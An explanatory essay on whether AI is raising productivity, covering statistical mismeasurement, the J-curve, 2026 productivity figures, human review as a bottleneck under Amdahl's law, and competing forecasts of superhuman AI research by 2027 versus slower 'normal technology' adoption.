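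Service prices are especially hard to adjust for quality because a lawyer or consultant rarely sells the same thing twice. Government services usually have no price, so statisticians often value them at what they cost to provide. That method records no extra output when a court makes better decisions with the same staff. Gross domestic product (GDP) excludes most unpaid work, so no price correction would count a family's cleaner sheets or a holiday it planned better with ChatGPT.

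However, some quality improvements that statisticians miss show up elsewhere in the figures. If a consultant's better report helps a factory make more cars, statisticians count the extra cars. They credit the gain to the factory instead of the consultant, but the total for the economy is about right.

### How much growth the statistics miss

In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, including 0.6 points from new products and better quality. When a better product drives an old one off the market, statisticians often assume that the quality-adjusted price changed at the same rate as the prices of surviving products, which misses much of the improvement. "Missing Growth from Creative Destruction" (2019), by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, estimates that this assumption hid about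 half a percentage point of American growth a year between 1983 and 2013.

Half a point of missed growth a year adds up to 16% over three decades, so the statistics leave out a lot of improvement. But this can't explain a change in the growth rate unless the amount missed also changed. American output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. To explain the slowdown, statisticians would have had to miss 1.5 points more growth a year in the second period than in the first. Aghion and his colleagues found an increase of less than 0.2 points.

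The economist Chad Syverson reached a similar conclusion in 2017. He calculated that without the slowdown, American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher. Estimates of the value of free internet services, which many people thought accounted for the missing output, fell far short of that. Productivity also slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that relied heavily on information technology. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016) found that measuring computers better would make the American slowdown look slightly larger, because the country made more of its own computers before 2005.

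The same reasoning limits how much AI-driven growth could be hidden today. By Americans' own estimates, the share of work hours saved by generative AI has risen by about 0.4 percentage points a year since late 2024. If workers put all that time into improvements worth as much as their usual work, and statisticians missed every one, official productivity growth would be about 0.4 points a year too low. That would be a serious error, but too small to hide a boom unless people save far more time than they think.

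### The Solow paradox and the J-curve

Economists had a similar puzzle with computers. *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary from Money and Banking, quotes economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, decades after the first office computers.

One explanation for such delays is that firms have to reorganise before a new technology raises their productivity. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* predicts that AI will require retraining, new management practices and costly experiments, and notes that some firms have already abandoned their trials. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first falls and then rises.

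Suppose a firm of 100 people takes ten of them off their usual work for a year to redesign its processes around AI. Output falls by 10%, and so does measured productivity, because statisticians don't count the redesign as an investment. If everyone returns to their usual work the next year and is 20% more productive than before, measured productivity rises by a third, from 90% to 120% of its original level. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting such hidden investments related to computers and software would have put American productivity about 16% above the official level by the end of 2017.

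A firm in the dip of a productivity J-curve can look just like a firm whose standards have risen, because in both, people work as long as before without raising measured output. But most of the first firm's work on redesigning its processes is temporary, and its output should grow once that work ends, whereas a higher standard takes extra work every year.

### Productivity in late 2026

American productivity, measured as output per hour, rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average since 1947. The figure covers only nonfarm businesses, so it leaves out most of what AI might do for courts, state schools and households.

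Quarterly figures are much less steady. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate of 3.6%, which is how much productivity would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued. Actual growth in the quarter was about 0.9%. In manufacturing, the annualised rate was only 0.3%. The first estimate for the second quarter was 1.4%, so productivity growth can look strong or weak depending on which quarter is chosen.

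Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has so far had a small effect on productivity across the economy. Growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI, and most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026, so it provides little evidence about the latest models. They think large, lasting effects are likely later.

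Changes in who has a job can also raise average output per hour. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to tighter immigration policy, which has removed workers from farming and construction, and to a sharp fall in temporary employment. If 90 workers each produce $100 an hour and ten produce $50, the average is $95. If those ten leave, the average rises about 5%, to $100, even though none of the remaining workers produces more.

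Signs that AI is raising productivity are stronger in the industries that use it most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the whole economy. The sector includes software firms, so the timing fits, but many of these firms also cut staff after hiring heavily in the pandemic, which could explain some of the growth. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they tell investors about productivity gains, but executives have an obvious reason to credit AI while investors are keen on it.

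It may take years to tell whether growth has really shifted. Williams (2026), who heads the New York Fed, discusses in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* how hard it is for policymakers to recognise such a change as it happens. Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026) reports his view that the economy at first responds to a lasting rise in productivity growth much as it would to a temporary one. The Federal Reserve's staff have begun to outline scenarios in which AI lifts growth above its long-run average, but EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* reports that the Fed's chair called these scenarios illustrations, not forecasts.

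### The slowest step limits the whole

Checking limits how much programmers gain from writing code faster, and the same holds for any process with a step that AI doesn't speed up. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80% of a process ten times faster, the whole process runs 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the process would run only five times as fast.

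Now suppose the slow part is review. A report takes 80 hours to draft and 20 to check, and AI makes drafting ten times faster:

| Case | Drafting hours | Review hours | Total hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 | 20 | 100 | – |
| AI drafts, same review | 8 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 times |
| Review takes 50% more work | 8 | 30 | 38 | 2.6 times |
| Review takes twice the work | 8 | 40 | 48 | 2.1 times |
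| Twice the review, AI does 90% of it ten times faster | 8 | 7.6 | 15.6 | 6.4 times |

If a higher standard doubles the work of review, the speedup falls from 3.6 to 2.1. Review would have to take 4.6 times as much work to cancel the gain completely. That much review is conceivable where a mistake could kill someone or where readers have stopped trusting polished drafts. Cho and colleagues note that high-stakes uses of AI may need verification and human oversight, which reduce the labour saved.

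The figures in the table also depend on people being able to switch from drafting to reviewing. Suppose the team has four people who only draft and one who only reviews, and all five are fully busy. AI lets the drafters produce ten times as many drafts, but the reviewer can still check only one every 20 hours, so the team finishes no more reports than before. To get the full 3.6-fold gain, most of the drafters would have to become reviewers, which could take years if reviewing requires a licence or long experience.

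The same arithmetic applies to the whole economy. Suppose AI makes a fifth of all work ten times as productive, people want goods and services in the same proportions as before, and displaced workers can move to the other four-fifths. Total output then rises by 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.02), or 22%. Spread over ten years, that adds about two percentage points a year to growth. This would roughly double America's current productivity growth, but it is far less than the tenfold gain in the affected work.

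### Forecasts of superhuman AI in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

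These dates are much earlier than the group's previous ones. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as only slightly shorter than before. The main reason for the change since August was METR's report that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration, as METR guesses, then AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even their most aggressive model in August gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

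They used several methods to estimate a date from the acceleration. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, and a later date when limited to runs that also match a smaller acceleration in May.

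The methods agree fairly well, but most of them assume that recent trends will continue, and METR's estimate is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a true pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was due to sell shares to the public soon after it came out.

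The slowest-step objection is weaker against METR's estimate than against forecasts based on how fast AI writes code. METR estimated how quickly finished models improve, so the estimate already reflects any time Anthropic's staff spent on checking. But today's pace is poor evidence of how much checking will matter later. If people's checking takes up 10% of the work behind each improvement and AI makes everything else twice as fast, progress is 1.8 times as fast, so checking hardly matters. If AI makes everything else 100 times as fast, progress is only 9.2 times as fast, because checking then takes up over nine-tenths of the time.

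The standard for checking could rise as well. A laboratory may want to test a model that can do its own research much more thoroughly than a chatbot, and OpenAI has already tightened security around its strongest models. The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they don't account for the possibility that companies or governments will require much more human approval. Lifland and colleagues want a slowdown, however. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make such an AI safe.

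### The case for slower change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their category of "normal" technology includes electricity and the internet. They argue that an invention changes the economy only after people have built useful products around it and organisations have adapted to those products.

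In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe software work as a sandwich of deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. AI speeds up the middle layer, but they argue that better models alone won't automate the other two.

In a September 2026 note, Narayanan used programming as a precedent for AI research. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the work that falls between well-defined tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential. He also notes that scientific progress has slowed by most measures while individual researchers have become more productive, and that AI could make this worse if everyone gets similar ideas from the same models.

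METR's estimate, published in November, is evidence against part of this argument. At Anthropic, automating tasks seems to have sped up progress, at least on problems with clear answers. But the amount of code grew far more than progress did, so other steps still limited the gain. It is also hard to conclude much from the unclear benefits to software users, because hardly anyone measures them.

The two forecasts are partly about different things. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates how fast models improve from how fast they affect society, which depends on deployment and adoption. A laboratory could automate its research in 2027, and hospitals and courts could still take another decade to adapt. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that self-improving AI could break the historical pattern, but argues that no laboratory achievement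 will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The two forecasts conflict more directly over what happens once AI beats top experts at virtually everything. Such an AI would be better than people at judging which product to build and whether it works, so lack of ability would no longer slow those steps. The "normal technology" forecast then holds only if customers, managers or regulators still want a person to decide and take responsibility. The faster forecast holds only if those groups drop that requirement wherever it would hold AI back, or if progress inside the laboratories does not depend on them.

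### When AI does the checking

A higher standard for checking slows change mainly when people have to do the extra checking. AI can already check some work. In the report example, review takes twice as much work as before, but the team still works 6.4 times as fast if AI does 90% of the review.

Carollo and colleagues cite the recent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. A computer can verify one version of OpenAI's proof step by step. People still have to confirm that the problem was stated correctly for the computer, but they don't have to check every line of the argument.

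Most work has no such test, and an AI reviewer may share the weaknesses of the AI that did the work. Suppose 10% of AI-written reports contain a serious error. A reviewer that catches 90% of errors would leave 1% of reports with one. But if the reviewer can't detect half of the errors because it was trained in the same way as the writer, and catches 90% of the rest, 5.5% of reports would still contain one. More rounds with the same reviewer wouldn't bring that below 5%. Getting lower would require a different kind of model, a real-world test or a person.

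People may also insist on human approval of work that AI could check better, as US regulators already do for most medical scans. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports the investor Marc Andreessen's warning that regulation could limit AI's economic impact. Narayanan agrees that people can be a bottleneck but thinks this is good, because it helps them stay in control. He quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely.

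How much such approval slows things down depends on what people have to approve. If each of 1,000 experiments a day needs ten minutes of a researcher's attention, a laboratory needs about 20 people reviewing full-time. If researchers approve the overall plan and inspect one experiment in a hundred, the laboratory needs less than two hours of one person's time a day, but they will miss many problems that a full review would catch.
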